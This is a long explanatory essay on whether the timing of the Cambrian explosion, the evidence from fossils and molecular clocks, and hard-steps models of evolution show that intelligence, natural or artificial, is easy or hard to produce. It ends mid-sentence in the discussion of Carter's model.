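# Does the Cambrian explosion show how hard intelligence is to evolve?

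## The argument from the Cambrian explosion to easy intelligence

The Cambrian explosion is the appearance of most major animal body plans in the fossil record early in the Cambrian period, which began about 539 million years ago. Earth was about four billion years old by then, and for most of that time microbes were the only life. Some people infer that intelligence evolves easily once conditions allow it. In their view, oxygen and complex cells took a long time to arrive, and brains followed almost at once. If they are right, intelligent life may be common on other planets. Several writers also treat this history as evidence about how hard it will be for engineers to build a thinking machine.

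The inference came up in October 2025 in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy whether years of AI research had left him more or less surprised that intelligence evolved. Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early days and later led Tesla's self-driving programme, said he was surprised. If he pictured a thousand planets like Earth, he felt intelligence would be "a fairly rare event". He then argued partly against this intuition. Bacteria lived for two billion years before anything more complex appeared, so complex cells are probably hard to evolve. Animals have existed for perhaps a tenth of Earth's lifespan, and on that timescale intelligence may be "not too tricky".

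Patel took the thought further, starting from a remark by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, that anyone who could build a squirrel would be most of the way to artificial general intelligence, a machine with the general abilities of a person. Patel said squirrel intelligence came "right after the Cambrian explosion", which he put at 600 million years ago and linked to a rise in oxygen. He suggested that once oxygen and complex cells were there, evolution could "just get the algorithm", so the algorithm may be simple. He immediately added that the speed might have been an accident, and that he did not know whether it meant the answer would be simple.

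Squirrels are mammals and evolved hundreds of millions of years after the Cambrian, so the claim has to be about a squirrel's level of ability. It is far from obvious that any Cambrian animal reached that level.

Karpathy answered with two tests. The first is how long evolution seems to have been stuck. He cited the biochemist Nick Lane on bacteria and archaea (another group of simple microbes), which evolved extremely diverse chemistry over two billion years without becoming anything like an animal. He knew of no comparable stall between animals and intelligence. The second test is how many times intelligence arose independently. Ravens are very clever and their brain parts differ a good deal from ours, which he took as a slight indication that intelligence evolved more than once.

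Counting origins seems the better test where it can be applied, because it draws on several events. A stall is a single duration, and it can have causes unrelated to how hard the innovation is, such as a lack of oxygen. But counting origins is little help in judging how hard it is to evolve what Karpathy found most surprising, a creature that "creates culture and knowledge and accumulates it", since only one living species has done so to any great extent.

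Animal-level intelligence here means flexible learning, memory and problem-solving of the kind seen in squirrels, crows or octopuses. Human-level intelligence means intelligence sufficient to build a cumulative culture and, in time, a scientific civilisation. Patel uses evidence about animal-level intelligence to draw a conclusion about human-level intelligence.

### A short timeline of Earth

Most of the dates below come from *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) and *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021). Ga means billion years ago, and Ma means million years ago. Eukaryotic cells, which make up animals, plants and fungi, are large and have a nucleus.

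| Event | Date | Share of Earth's history already past |
|---|---|---|
| Earth forms | 4.6 Ga | 0% |
| Earliest evidence of life | 4.1–3.5 Ga | 11–24% |
| Traces of oxygen stay in the air for good | 2.4–2.2 Ga | 48–52% |
| Eukaryotic cells | 1.9–1.6 Ga | 59–65% |
| Cambrian period begins | 539 Ma | 88% |
| Oxygen settles near its present level | 420–400 Ma | 91% |
| *Homo sapiens* | at least 200,000 years ago | over 99.9% |
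| A brighter Sun ends complex life | 0.8–1.3 billion years from now | – |

Karpathy's figure of two billion years of microbes fits these dates, which put 1.6 to 2.5 billion years between the first evidence of life and the first eukaryotic cells. His figure of a tenth of Earth's lifespan is also about right, since 539 million years is 12% of the planet's age. Whether that counts as quick depends on the comparison, because 539 million years is a much larger share of the time available for animals to evolve intelligence. If complex life has another 0.8 to 1.3 billion years, humans appeared between 29% and 40% of the way through the time that animals will have had from the Cambrian onwards.

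The history of oxygen is more complicated than the conversation suggested. Mills and colleagues describe a first lasting rise, to at least a hundred-thousandth of the present level, followed by a long period of low oxygen and then an unsteady increase. In their account, oxygen reached a stable level close to today's only after the Cambrian explosion. The event that Patel placed at 600 Ma would belong to the unsteady increase, and geologists dispute how much it affected when animals appeared.

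### The argument as four premises

Patel was thinking aloud and did not set the argument out in steps. To get from the fossils to a conclusion about engineering, it needs four premises:

1. Brains came soon after conditions on Earth allowed them.
2. A short wait means an easy step.
3. Animal-level intelligence is most of the way to human-level intelligence.
4. What was easy for evolution is not very hard for engineers.

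The first two premises together imply that animal-level intelligence was easy to evolve. The third extends this, more or less, to human-level intelligence. The fourth applies the result to machines, so someone who only wants to know about evolution doesn't need it.

Premise 1 depends on when the environment could first have supported a brain and when the first brain evolved. Both dates are uncertain, and an error of a hundred million years in either would mean that the first brain evolved after a long delay rather than immediately. Patel's own hedge applies to Premise 2, since a single short wait may be luck.

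Premise 3 is hard to assess because "most of the way" has no obvious unit. Measured in years, the premise looks doubtful. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi's blog commentary on the interview, summarises the exchange and adds that human intelligence "took a lot longer" than the squirrel's. However, Sutton's remark was about what remains for an engineer to work out, and half a billion years of evolution could have gone mostly into other things.

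Earlier in the interview, Karpathy had expressed doubts about the kind of comparison made in premise 4. He pointed out that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes because evolution built the ability in. Developers train language models to imitate human-written text, a different process with different products, so he is wary of analogies with animals.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, trace an older, shorter version of the argument to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, among others. As they formalise it, evolution produced human intelligence, so producing it was "non-hard" for evolution, so engineers should not find it extremely difficult either and will probably manage it before too long. This version doesn't need premise 3, because it starts from human intelligence and never mentions squirrels. Its weakness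 is that any being able to consider the argument will find that evolution produced its own kind of mind, however unlikely that was.

Patel's starting point is better in this respect, because it could have turned out false. Geologists might have found that oxygen-rich seas were full of animals without brains for a billion years. If the starting point is true, it can therefore provide some evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

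### Three meanings of difficulty

In these premises, "easy" and "hard" can refer to how long evolution would take, on average, to produce the innovation on one planet once conditions allowed it. They can also refer to the fraction of planets that succeed, or to the effort a designer would need to build the same thing on purpose. Shulman and Bostrom define their terms by the fraction of planets. Under what they call Non-hard Intelligence, most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence, while under Hard Intelligence only one in 10^1000 does.

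In the simplest model, waiting time and fraction amount to the same thing. Suppose that an innovation has a constant chance of occurring in each year, with an expected wait of *b* years, and that the planet allows *T* years. The share of planets that get the innovation in time is then

1 − e^(−*T*/*b*).

Suppose *T*, the time a planet allows, is a billion years. A step with an expected wait of 100 million years then succeeds on more than 99.99% of planets. With an expected wait of ten billion years, it succeeds on about 9.5%, and with a trillion years, about 0.1%. The first is an easy step, and the other two are hard steps, meaning that their expected wait is longer than *T*. This model makes premise 2 appealing because if brains evolved quickly, the expected wait was probably short, and nearly every similar planet should then have them.

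A footnote in Shulman and Bostrom suggests how nervous systems could evolve easily even if human-level intelligence does not. Some early nervous systems may be better suited than others to growing into a human-level brain, and whichever kind evolves first may occupy the niches in which a rival could have emerged. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that some nervous system evolves within ten million years on every planet with animals, but only one design in a thousand can ever be scaled up to human level, and the first design to appear permanently shuts out all the others.

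Brains then appear quickly on every planet, but only one planet in a thousand can go on to evolve human-level intelligence. People on such a planet see from their fossils how quickly brains appeared and conclude that minds like theirs must be common. They are wrong by a factor of a thousand, and they could not have detected the error from the dates. The choice of nervous system in this story is a try-once step, meaning a condition that is settled at a single moment and cannot be attempted again.

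The waiting time and the fraction of planets don't determine how much effort a designer would need. An engineer on the lucky planet who knew nothing about brains might have to try around a thousand designs, but a failed design would not stop the engineer from trying another. At an hour per trial, the problem would take a few months, but at ten years per trial it would be close to hopeless for one team. Shulman and Bostrom allow that engineers may also run into dead ends, though people are better than evolution at abandoning an approach.

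Some things are hard for evolution but not for people. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. Random mutation makes small changes to what already exists, over many generations and in large populations. People have much less time and far fewer trials, but they can plan and use theory to skip most of the search. Shulman therefore treats evolution's record as an upper bound on difficulty, which engineers should expect to beat by a margin that varies with the problem.

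### Reasoning from one history

To estimate a probability from frequencies, we have to choose which cases to count. This set of cases is called the reference class. A forty-year-old smoker's estimated chance of living to eighty depends on whether we count all forty-year-olds, all smokers, or all smokers in one town, and we can't determine which class to use from the figures alone. Insurers can manage this problem because each class contains thousands of people.

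We can't estimate how often intelligence evolves from Earth's history alone. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recount a debate in which the biologist Ernst Mayr observed that only one of the roughly 50 billion species that have lived on Earth evolved human-level intelligence, so the probability must be tiny. If we count planets known to have life instead, intelligence evolved on one out of one. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied to Mayr that extrapolating from Earth is either valid, in which case we should expect Earth to be an average sample, or improper, in which case Mayr's argument fails too. The reply is fair, but it doesn't give an estimate of the probability. Species are a poor substitute for independent trials because they descend from one another and compete, and one planet is too small a sample to give a meaningful frequency.

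The single case is also biased by an observation selection effect, which arises because only some histories contain anyone to observe them. Shulman explains this by comparing intelligence with sonar. Bats have sonar, so it probably isn't ridiculously hard to evolve. If it were, we would not expect to find it here. The same reasoning about intelligence is suspect, because creatures who can ask how hard intelligence is to evolve will always find that it evolved on their planet.

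Shulman and Bostrom consider two hypotheses about sonar and give each a 50% probability. On the first, sonar exists on 100% of planets with relevantly similar observers, and on the second, it exists on 1%. Finding sonar on Earth is a hundred times more probable on the first hypothesis, so the finding raises that hypothesis's probability to about 99%. If the hypotheses are about intelligence instead, each stays at 50%, because every planet with observers has intelligence, however rare such planets are, and finding it on Earth is therefore certain on both hypotheses.

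That result depends on treating Earth as a random draw from planets with civilisations. If Earth is instead treated as a random draw from all planets with life, the existence of humans becomes strong evidence that intelligence is common. The two problems are therefore connected, and philosophers disagree about how to choose the group Earth is drawn from. Their two rival rules are called the Self-Sampling Assumption and the Self-Indication Assumption. The dispute would matter much less if astronomers could inspect a thousand planets with life from a distance, because they could count those where brains never appeared or never got past the level of a worm. We can't make that count with only one history, and ours is one in which everything needed for us went right.

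Observer selection also affects the timing that Patel's version relies on. Observers with brains will always find brains somewhere in their ancestry, but this only partly constrains when those brains evolved. As Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress, we can only observe transitions that happened fast enough to fit within Earth's habitable lifetime. We should therefore expect some tendency towards short waits in any history that ends with observers, even if the average wait is very long.

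Our existence does not guarantee that innovations evolved outside our own ancestry. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was, according to Shulman and Bostrom, a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. For humans to exist, only one line of its descendants had to become clever, so octopuses did not have to become clever too.

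## When animals and brains appeared

Premise 1 is that brains appeared soon after conditions on Earth allowed them. To test it, we need dates for the first animals and the first brains. The start of the Cambrian is a poor estimate of either date. The wormlike ancestor that humans share with octopuses lived before the Cambrian and already had a simple nervous system.

### How long the explosion lasted

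Geologists place the start of the Cambrian at the first appearance of the fossil burrow *Treptichnus pedum*. Most of the famous Cambrian animals came later. *Ecological innovations in the Cambrian* describes rather sparse life at the base of the period, mainly tubes of uncertain origin. *At the Origin of Animals* dates the great radiation of trilobites, an extinct group of armoured arthropods, to around 520 Ma. The explosion lasted about 20 million years if counted from the burrow to the trilobites.

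Other definitions make the explosion longer. Zhuravlev and Wood (2018), in *The two phases of the Cambrian Explosion*, counted 430 species of molluscs, brachiopods and similar animals with skeletons from Siberia. Species that probably belonged to extinct side branches appeared around 542 Ma and collapsed in an extinction around 513 Ma. Members of the living groups appeared around 537 Ma, diversified around 522 Ma and lost little in the extinction. On this account, the explosion lasted about 30 million years. *Exploring the Causes of the Cambrian Explosion* dates it to 560–520 Ma, a span of 40 million years. *The evolutionary dynamics of the early Palaeozoic marine biodiversity accumulation* reports that genera originated and died out much faster on average during the Cambrian than afterwards. The whole period lasted over 50 million years, which is still only about 1% of Earth's history.

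### Animals before the Cambrian

The Ediacaran period, from 635 to 539 Ma, came just before the Cambrian. Many of its fossils look like fronds or quilted pillows, and SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover the Oldest Known Fossils of Humans' Closest Invertebrate Relatives* reports that researchers have classified them as everything from lichens to an extinct kingdom. The oldest fossils widely accepted as animals date from about 574 Ma and include *Charnia*, a frond from Newfoundland. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (Carlisle, Yin and colleagues, 2024) follows a recent reinterpretation of *Charnia* as an early offshoot of the line that led to jellyfish, insects and people. On this view, *Charnia* had no muscles or nervous system.

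Seafloor trails from about 566 Ma suggest an animal with muscles, although palaeontologists disagree about what kind of animal made them. Better evidence of bilaterians, animals with matching left and right sides, dates from between 560 and 555 Ma. Every living animal with a brain belongs to this group.

For a long time the evidence for Ediacaran bilaterians was mostly burrows and trails. In April 2026, *The dawn of the Phanerozoic* (Li and colleagues) described body fossils from Jiangchuan in southwest China. The site is between 554 and 539 million years old and has yielded more than 700 specimens, including several kinds of worm and the oldest known deuterostomes, the branch that includes starfish and vertebrates. AP's *How we came to be* (2026) reported that most of the outside experts it contacted accepted the fossils as complex animals, but Jonathan Antcliffe of the University of Lausanne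 questioned whether the evidence was sufficient.

The Jiangchuan fossils move the earliest known appearance of these groups back by only about four million years. They matter more as evidence of gaps in the fossil record. The Miaohe fossils, also from South China, are of similar age and formed in a similar way, but they are mostly seaweeds and include no certain animals. Someone who had only the Miaohe fossils might have concluded that animals did not yet exist.

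### Dating animals from their genes

Biologists can also estimate when two groups split without a fossil of the event. They use a method called a molecular clock, which involves comparing the same gene or protein in living species. Mutations accumulate in both lines after a split, so more differences mean an older split. For example, if two species differ at 4% of the sites in a protein and fossils date their split to 100 Ma, then two other species that differ at 8% split about 200 Ma, assuming the protein changes at a steady rate.

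The real rate varies considerably. A branch with many mutations may be old and slow or young and fast, and researchers can't tell which from the sequences alone. Current methods therefore let the rate vary between branches and use fossils to limit the possible dates. A group's oldest fossil gives its minimum age. For a maximum, researchers look for older rocks that should have preserved members of the group but contain none. This evidence is much weaker because it relies on the absence of fossils.

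dos Reis, Thawornwattana and colleagues (2015), in *Uncertainty in the Timing of Origin of Animals*, used 203 proteins to measure how much such choices matter. They varied the fossil limits, the model of changing rates, the grouping of the proteins and the shape of the family tree. Their combined range for the last common ancestor of all living animals was 833–650 Ma, and for that of living bilaterians 688–596 Ma. Even this understates the uncertainty. It leaves out alternative family trees and the two most pessimistic readings of the fossil record, one of which put bilaterians at 759–685 Ma. They concluded that the main animal groups had diverged well before the Cambrian, and that what exploded was the number of fossils. They also thought the dates far too loose to test what had caused animals to diversify.

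Nine years later, Carlisle and colleagues obtained younger and much more precise dates. They took their maximum ages from two Chinese deposits, Lantian (about 602 Ma) and Weng'an (about 587 Ma), which preserve delicate organisms but no certain animals. They reasoned that animals had probably not evolved by the time of Lantian, nor bilaterians by the time of Weng'an.

In *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (October 2026) tested the reasoning about Weng'an against a deposit in Mongolia. The Kheseen fossils share several species with Weng'an and preserve equally fine detail. They formed between about 550 and 526 Ma, when animals were certainly alive, yet they include no definite animals. The lack of animal fossils at Kheseen must therefore have a cause other than animals not existing,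 and the same cause could apply at Weng'an. The team then reran the molecular clock with different maximum ages.

| Analysis | Maximum age set for animals | Last common ancestor of living animals | Last common ancestor of living bilaterians |
|---|---|---|---|
| dos Reis and colleagues | 833 Ma | 833–650 Ma | 688–596 Ma |
| Carlisle and colleagues | 609 Ma | 599–590 Ma | 578–568 Ma |
| Lole Durbin and colleagues, using a fossil deposit in the United States | about 751 Ma | 773–719 Ma | 693–642 Ma |
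| Lole Durbin and colleagues, using the first lasting rise in oxygen | about 2,300 Ma | 904–724 Ma | 760–650 Ma |

The estimated date for the origin of animals depends mostly on the maximum age the analysis allows. When Lole Durbin and colleagues moved that maximum by 240 million years, the estimate moved by 200 million. As the maximum approached the age of the oldest animal fossils, the uncertainty shrank from 94 million years either way to about three, even though the genetic data didn't change. The precision of the 2024 dates is therefore not a reason to prefer them.

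Lole Durbin and colleagues favour an origin of animals between about 800 and 700 million years ago. Their preferred limits also rest on rocks without animal fossils, and they suggest allowing a 30% chance that such a limit is wrong instead of the usual 2.5%. Fatty molecules typical of sponges, found in rocks about 650 million years old, offer some independent support for an early date. Dos Reis and colleagues attributed the molecules to bacteria, and Carlisle and colleagues also treated them as doubtful evidence, but Lole Durbin and colleagues describe an emerging consensus that sponges made them. If sponges did make them, animals existed at least 50 million years earlier than the 2024 estimate.

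If animals originated at 700 Ma, they left no undisputed body fossils for more than 100 million years. Such a gap is plausible because two populations can separate genetically long before their descendants look different, and because the earliest animals were probably tiny and soft. Nematode worms, for example, are abundant in the sea today but have a very poor marine fossil record.

### The push of the past

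A burst of new species at the start of a group's history can also result from the way we choose which groups to study. Budd and Mann (2018) analyse this effect, which they call the push of the past, in *History is written by the victors*. A group that happens to multiply quickly at the start is less likely to die out while it is small, so the groups that survive for hundreds of millions of years tend to be ones that multiplied quickly early on.

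In their model, each species has a constant chance λ per million years of splitting in two and a constant chance μ of going extinct. Let *s* be the probability that a group founded by one species still has living members today. If the founder splits at once, there are two lines that might last, and the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *s*)² = *s*(2 − *s*).

So immediate splits are 2 − *s* times as common among surviving groups as among all groups. For ancient groups *s* is very small, so the survivors start by splitting at about 2λ, twice the underlying rate. They also can't have had an extinction at the very beginning, because losing their only species would have ended the group. Their growth therefore starts at about 2λ and falls towards the long-run average, λ − μ.

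The effect is large when species turn over quickly. Budd and Mann take a group that began 500 million years ago, has 10,000 living species, and loses species at a rate of 0.5 per species per million years. To reach that size, its species must split at a rate of 0.5107, so the long-run growth rate is only 0.0107. The expected growth rate at the start is about 1, nearly a hundred times higher. Without this early burst, growth at the long-run rate would have produced about 210 species. Only 2.1% of groups with these rates would last 500 million years, and half would be gone within two million years.

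In this model, the environment stays constant and no species acquires a useful new gene. A burst near the start of the animal record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that some barrier, such as a lack of oxygen, had just lifted. But the model counts species, and more species do not necessarily mean new body plans or better brains. Budd and Mann acknowledge in later work that the evidence linking the two rates is mixed. Chance may not fully explain the species counts either. *Ecological innovations in the Cambrian* argues that trilobites spread too fast, and later disappeared too completely, for their fate to have been purely random.

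### Whether the clocks run too old

Molecular clocks use living species, so they trace only the lines of descent that survived, and the push of the past does not distort those lines in the same way. Budd and Mann (2020), in *Survival and selection biases in early animal evolution*, identify a related bias that does affect clocks, the large clade effect. (A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants.) Biologists pay most attention to groups with very many living species, which tend to have branched unusually often when they were young. A dating program that expects an average amount of branching will account for the extra branches by estimating that the group is older than it is.

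To measure this, Budd and Mann simulated 40 family trees. Each had 200 living species and a true age of 100 million years, but their growth rates differed, so 200 species ranged from a tenth of the expected number to ten times it. They simulated DNA evolving along the branches and gave the results to a standard dating program, BEAST2. It overestimated the ages of groups that were larger than expected and underestimated the ages of smaller ones. At the scale of the Cambrian, a group twice the expected size that began around 545 Ma would seem to have begun around 625 Ma. About a tenth of groups would be at least twice the expected size by chance.

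An error of 80 million years would account for much of the gap between fossil and clock dates, but it's less clear that real studies make an error that large. The simulations used only 1,000 DNA sites, and the error shrank when Budd and Mann added more. Dos Reis and colleagues used 38,577 protein sites and a program that handles the branching model differently. Carlisle and colleagues reply that the bias should be obvious in arthropods, because the group is extremely large, yet the fossil and clock dates for arthropods roughly agree.

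Budd and Mann's other argument is based on the order of the fossils. The first signs of animals appear at roughly 571 Ma, of animals with muscles at 566 Ma, of bilaterians at 556 Ma, of the living bilaterian groups at 546 Ma, and of one major branch within them at 535 Ma. This is the order in which they must have evolved. If all five had existed long before they left fossils, and their first fossils had then appeared at random, the order would probably be scrambled. In 100,000 simulations, the correct sequence became very unlikely once the average delay between a group's origin and its first fossil exceeded about ten million years.

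This is good evidence against long delays that vary independently from group to group, but weaker evidence against a shared delay. If all early animals were too small to leave traces until something allowed them to grow, they could have entered the fossil record late and still roughly in order. Budd and Mann find it implausible that so many lineages would have stayed tiny for so long, especially since other large animals lived in the Ediacaran. The dispute remains open, and animals could reasonably have originated at any time from about 800 Ma to the early Ediacaran.

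### What may have caused the explosion

The cause of the Cambrian explosion matters to premise 1 because it affects what counts as the conditions for a brain. Charles Marshall's 2006 review, *Explaining the Cambrian "Explosion" of Animals*, classifies the proposed causes as environmental, developmental or ecological. Oxygen is the main proposed environmental cause.

The developmental explanation concerns the genes that lay out an embryo, such as the Hox genes, which help determine what grows where along the body. A small change in when or where these genes are active can alter a whole body part, so animals with a rich set of them can evolve many body plans from similar materials. But dos Reis and colleagues note that much of this genetic toolkit is older than animals, so its existence alone can't explain why animals diversified when they did.

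Ecological explanations focus on how animals affect one another. Once some animals hunt, others benefit from shells, burrows, speed or eyes, and each defence favours better hunters. Marshall argues that such interactions gave animals more needs to meet at once, so many different bodies became workable compromises. This would help explain why body plans multiplied so quickly. The same interactions would also make better senses and nervous systems more valuable.

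*Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution* estimates how fast different traits evolved along the animal family tree. Evolution sped up first in traits related to development and reproduction, in the middle of the Ediacaran. Rates for nervous-system traits peaked late in that period, and rates for feeding and locomotion peaked around its end and the start of the Cambrian. The study finds that the rates mostly do not help to choose between the explanations, although the sequence might seem to favour genes as the first cause and ecology as the second. *Exploring the Causes of the Cambrian Explosion*, from 2025, still calls the problem unresolved.

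If oxygen was the trigger, the wait for brains began when the oceans had enough of it. If predation was the trigger, the wait began when there were animals worth hunting or escaping, and the time before that counts toward the evolution of animals instead. The same fossils can therefore imply that brains evolved very soon after animals needed them, but that those animals took a long time to evolve.

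### When brains appeared

A nervous system is a network of nerve cells, which may be spread through the body, as in a jellyfish. A brain is a concentration of nerve cells, usually near the front. Soft tissue decays quickly, so the early evidence is indirect. An animal that crawled with muscles at 566 Ma very probably had nerves to control them. *Auroralumina*, a relative of jellyfish from about 561 Ma, probably had nerves too, since its living relatives do. The bilaterians that made trails a few million years later moved in one direction, and such animals benefit from having their senses and nerve cells at the front. The first brain likely evolved some time in the Ediacaran, though this evidence doesn't establish when.

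The oldest fossils that may show a brain directly are Cambrian. The best known is *Fuxianhuia*, an arthropod from Chengjiang in Yunnan, about 518 million years old. Dark traces in its head have the outline of a brain with lobes serving the eyes, though some palaeontologists suspect that bacteria produced part of this pattern after the animal died. Its large, stalked eyes also suggest a brain, because they would have been of little use without nerve tissue to process their signals. The same deposits contain small fish-like animals with eyes and a distinct head, which are among the earliest known vertebrates.

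The animals whose intelligence impresses people came much later. Dos Reis and colleagues put the last common ancestor of living mammals at 205–165 Ma. For living birds, Budd and Mann cite an estimate of about 120 Ma, which other researchers consider too old. Most of today's bird species descend from a radiation after the mass extinction at 66 Ma. The oldest fossils usually accepted as squirrels are about 36 million years old. Squirrels might be somewhat older, but not by enough to help Patel, because the common ancestor of rodents and primates lived only 140–61 Ma.

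How long intelligence took to evolve depends on which two events we measure between. The figures below are in millions of years, rounded where the dates are uncertain.

| Start of the wait | Until a Cambrian brain (518 Ma) | Until squirrels (36 Ma) | Until *Homo sapiens* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First animals, on the older clock dates (800–700 Ma) | 180–280 | 660–760 | 700–800 |
| First animals, on the younger clock dates (599–590 Ma) | 70–80 | 550–560 | 590–600 |
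| Oldest widely accepted animal fossils (574 Ma) | 56 | 538 | 574 |
| Start of the Cambrian (539 Ma) | 21 | 503 | 539 |

Patel's "right after the Cambrian explosion" is accurate only if the wait is counted as ending with a Cambrian brain. Read that way, premise 1 holds despite most of the disputes over dates. If the estimates for the end of complex life are right, a brain had appeared within the first fifth of the time that animals are likely to have on Earth, even if animals began 800 million years ago. If the wait has to end with an actual squirrel, it lasted about 500 million years and the premise fails.

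The first appearance of a squirrel's level of ability is much harder to date. A fossil can preserve the shape of a brain but doesn't show what the animal could learn. *Fuxianhuia*'s behavior may have been as flexible as a modern crab's or much less so, and there is no way to test which. The date when animal-level intelligence first appeared is therefore uncertain by hundreds of millions of years.

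## Hard steps and the time they take when evolution succeeds

Premise 2 is that a short wait means an easy step. *A Lonely Universe*, a review essay in *Inference*, applies the same reasoning to the origin of life: the faster life began on Earth, the more probable it is on other planets. The essay introduces the idea with a scientist who gives crows a range of puzzles without knowing how hard each one is. The scientist can tell which puzzles are hard by timing every crow, including those that never finish. But if the scientist only watches films of crows that succeeded within an hour, even a puzzle that defeats 999 crows in a thousand will seem to take less than an hour.

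We are in the second position when we look at our own ancestry. We can see how much this matters by averaging the wait on only the planets that succeed, using the same three expected waits as before and again allowing each planet a billion years.

| Expected wait | Planets that succeed in time | Average wait on those planets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | over 99.99% | 100 million years |
| 10 billion years | 9.5% | 492 million years |
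| 1 trillion years | 0.1% | 500 million years |

The trillion-year step is a hundred times harder than the ten-billion-year step, but on planets where it happens within the billion years allowed, it takes only about 8 million years longer on average. When the expected wait is much longer than the time allowed, success is almost equally likely in every year, so the average time of success is close to the middle of the billion years.

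### Carter's three timescales

In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), the astrophysicist Brandon Carter used this effect to argue that intelligence is hard to evolve. He compared three lengths of time. The first is the time evolution on Earth took to produce a scientific civilisation, about 4 billion years. The second is the time the Sun burns hydrogen steadily, about 10 billion years, which Carter took as the time allowed. The third is the average time evolution would need to produce a civilisation on a planet like Earth if nothing cut it short. Nobody knows whether that average is much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, about the same, or much longer.

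Carter thought it implausible from the start that intelligence would typically take about as long to evolve as the Sun lasts. The pace of evolution depends on the complexity of living things, and the Sun's lifetime depends on the weakness of gravity, so it would be a coincidence if the two times were similar.

A much shorter average wait conflicts with the evidence. If civilisation depended on one step with an average wait of 100 million years, the chance of still waiting after 4 billion years would be e^(−40), or about four in a billion billion. Carter could think of no particular reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed.

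That leaves an average time much longer than the Sun's lifetime. Most planets would run out of time before a civilisation evolves. The few that succeed have to be much faster than average, but being faster still is even less likely, so most of them use up a good part of the time allowed. Our civilisation appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's lifetime, which fits this well. If Carter is right, civilisations are very rare. With ten hard steps and an average time a hundred times the Sun's lifetime, he put the chance of success on a planet like ours below one in 10^20, which would probably make us the only civilisation in the visible universe.

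Carter's argument is strong only for someone who already takes extremely long averages seriously. How unlikely it is that the average time to evolve intelligence is close to the Sun's lifetime depends on the range we considered possible beforehand. Suppose we thought the average was equally likely to fall within each power of ten from a million years to 10^20 years. It would then have only a 7% chance of being within a factor of three of the Sun's lifetime, and a 68% chance of being longer than that. Once we exclude the short averages, a much longer average is about ten times as likely as a similar one. But if the range stops at 10^12 years, it is only about 1.6 times as likely. The argument also assumes that no slow process, such as the rise of oxygen, held up evolution that would otherwise have been quick.

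Carter's conclusion, if correct, applies to the whole path from a lifeless planet to a civilisation, and one very hard step anywhere on that path would be enough to make it true. Brains could therefore be easy to evolve on every planet with animals, as Patel suggested, even if the origin of life or the last stage in the evolution of human intelligence was extremely hard. The conclusion still matters for Patel's argument because it means we can't assume that the steps in our own past were easy.

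### Why evolution might have to wait

Natural selection can work quickly. Carter estimated that even in a slowly breeding species like ours, a modest advantage could cause major changes within a few thousand generations, or less than 100,000 years. Steady selection towards humans could therefore have produced us tens of thousands of times faster than evolution actually did.

Selection favours whatever is useful at the time, which changes with the climate and with other species, so it did not steadily favour the same traits. In Carter's model, a lineage therefore passes a step only when circumstances happen to favour that step. He represents this as a fixed chance of passing the step each year.

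That chance can vary enormously between traits. Carter expected eyes to evolve quickly because even a crude light detector is useful almost everywhere. Wings evolved in only a few lineages, presumably because a partly formed wing is usually a burden. As far as he knew, no organism had ever evolved a freely turning wheel, so the expected wait for one may be longer than the age of the Earth.

Whether a step is hard also depends on how much time is available. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, illustrates this with dice. Two sixes in a row are easy to get in several hundred throws, but unlikely in a dozen.

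### The timetable of a successful planet

The economist Robin Hanson worked out what happens when several hard steps have to follow one another. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, gives a short derivation. Suppose that human-level intelligence requires *n* hard steps and that the planet allows *T* years. Once the previous step is complete, step *i* has a constant chance of 1/*b*ᵢ per year, so its expected wait is *b*ᵢ years, and every *b*ᵢ is much longer than *T*. The probability density for the steps to take exactly *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ years is

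(1/*b*₁) e^(−*x*₁/*b*₁) × (1/*b*₂) e^(−*x*₂/*b*₂) × … × (1/*b*ₙ) e^(−*x*ₙ/*b*ₙ).

On a successful planet, every *x* is shorter than *T* and so much shorter than its *b*. This makes each exponential close to 1. For example, if a step has an expected wait of 100 billion years and takes 5.5 billion, its exponential is e^(−0.055), or about 0.95. Setting them all to 1 leaves

1/(*b*₁*b*₂…*b*ₙ).

Because the times have dropped out, any timetable that fits into *T* is about as likely as any other. We could simulate a successful planet by picking *n* dates at random, each equally likely to fall anywhere in the *T* years. The earliest is the date of the first step, the next is the date of the second, and so on.

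The difficulty of the steps now affects only how many planets succeed. That share is approximately

*T*ⁿ / (*n*! × *b*₁*b*₂…*b*ₙ).

The *n*! (the number of ways to order *n* things) appears because only one order of the steps counts as success. If there are two steps, with expected waits of 10*T* and 1,000*T*, about one planet in 20,000 succeeds. Making the second step a thousand times harder reduces this to one in 20 million, but barely changes the average dates of the two steps on successful planets.

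To find those average dates, imagine a circular track of length *T* with *n* + 1 points placed on it at random. Nothing distinguishes one gap from another, so all *n* + 1 gaps have the same average length, *T*/(*n* + 1). If we cut the track at one of the points and straighten it, we get a line of length *T* with *n* random dates on it. Three results follow:

- Step *k* is complete, on average, at *kT*/(*n* + 1).
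- The average wait for each hard step is *T*/(*n* + 1), and so is the average time left after the last one.
- If all the steps are complete by *T*, the chance that they were already complete by an earlier time *t* is (*t*/*T*)ⁿ. Each of the *n* random dates has a chance of *t*/*T* of falling before *t*, and all of them must.

These results don't require the steps to happen in a fixed order. In Carter's 1983 model, the steps happen independently, and the result is the same power of *n*. A fixed order makes success rarer, but it doesn't change when the first, second or last completed step tends to occur.

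In his 2007 paper, Carter also gives the probability density for the date of step *k*, which is

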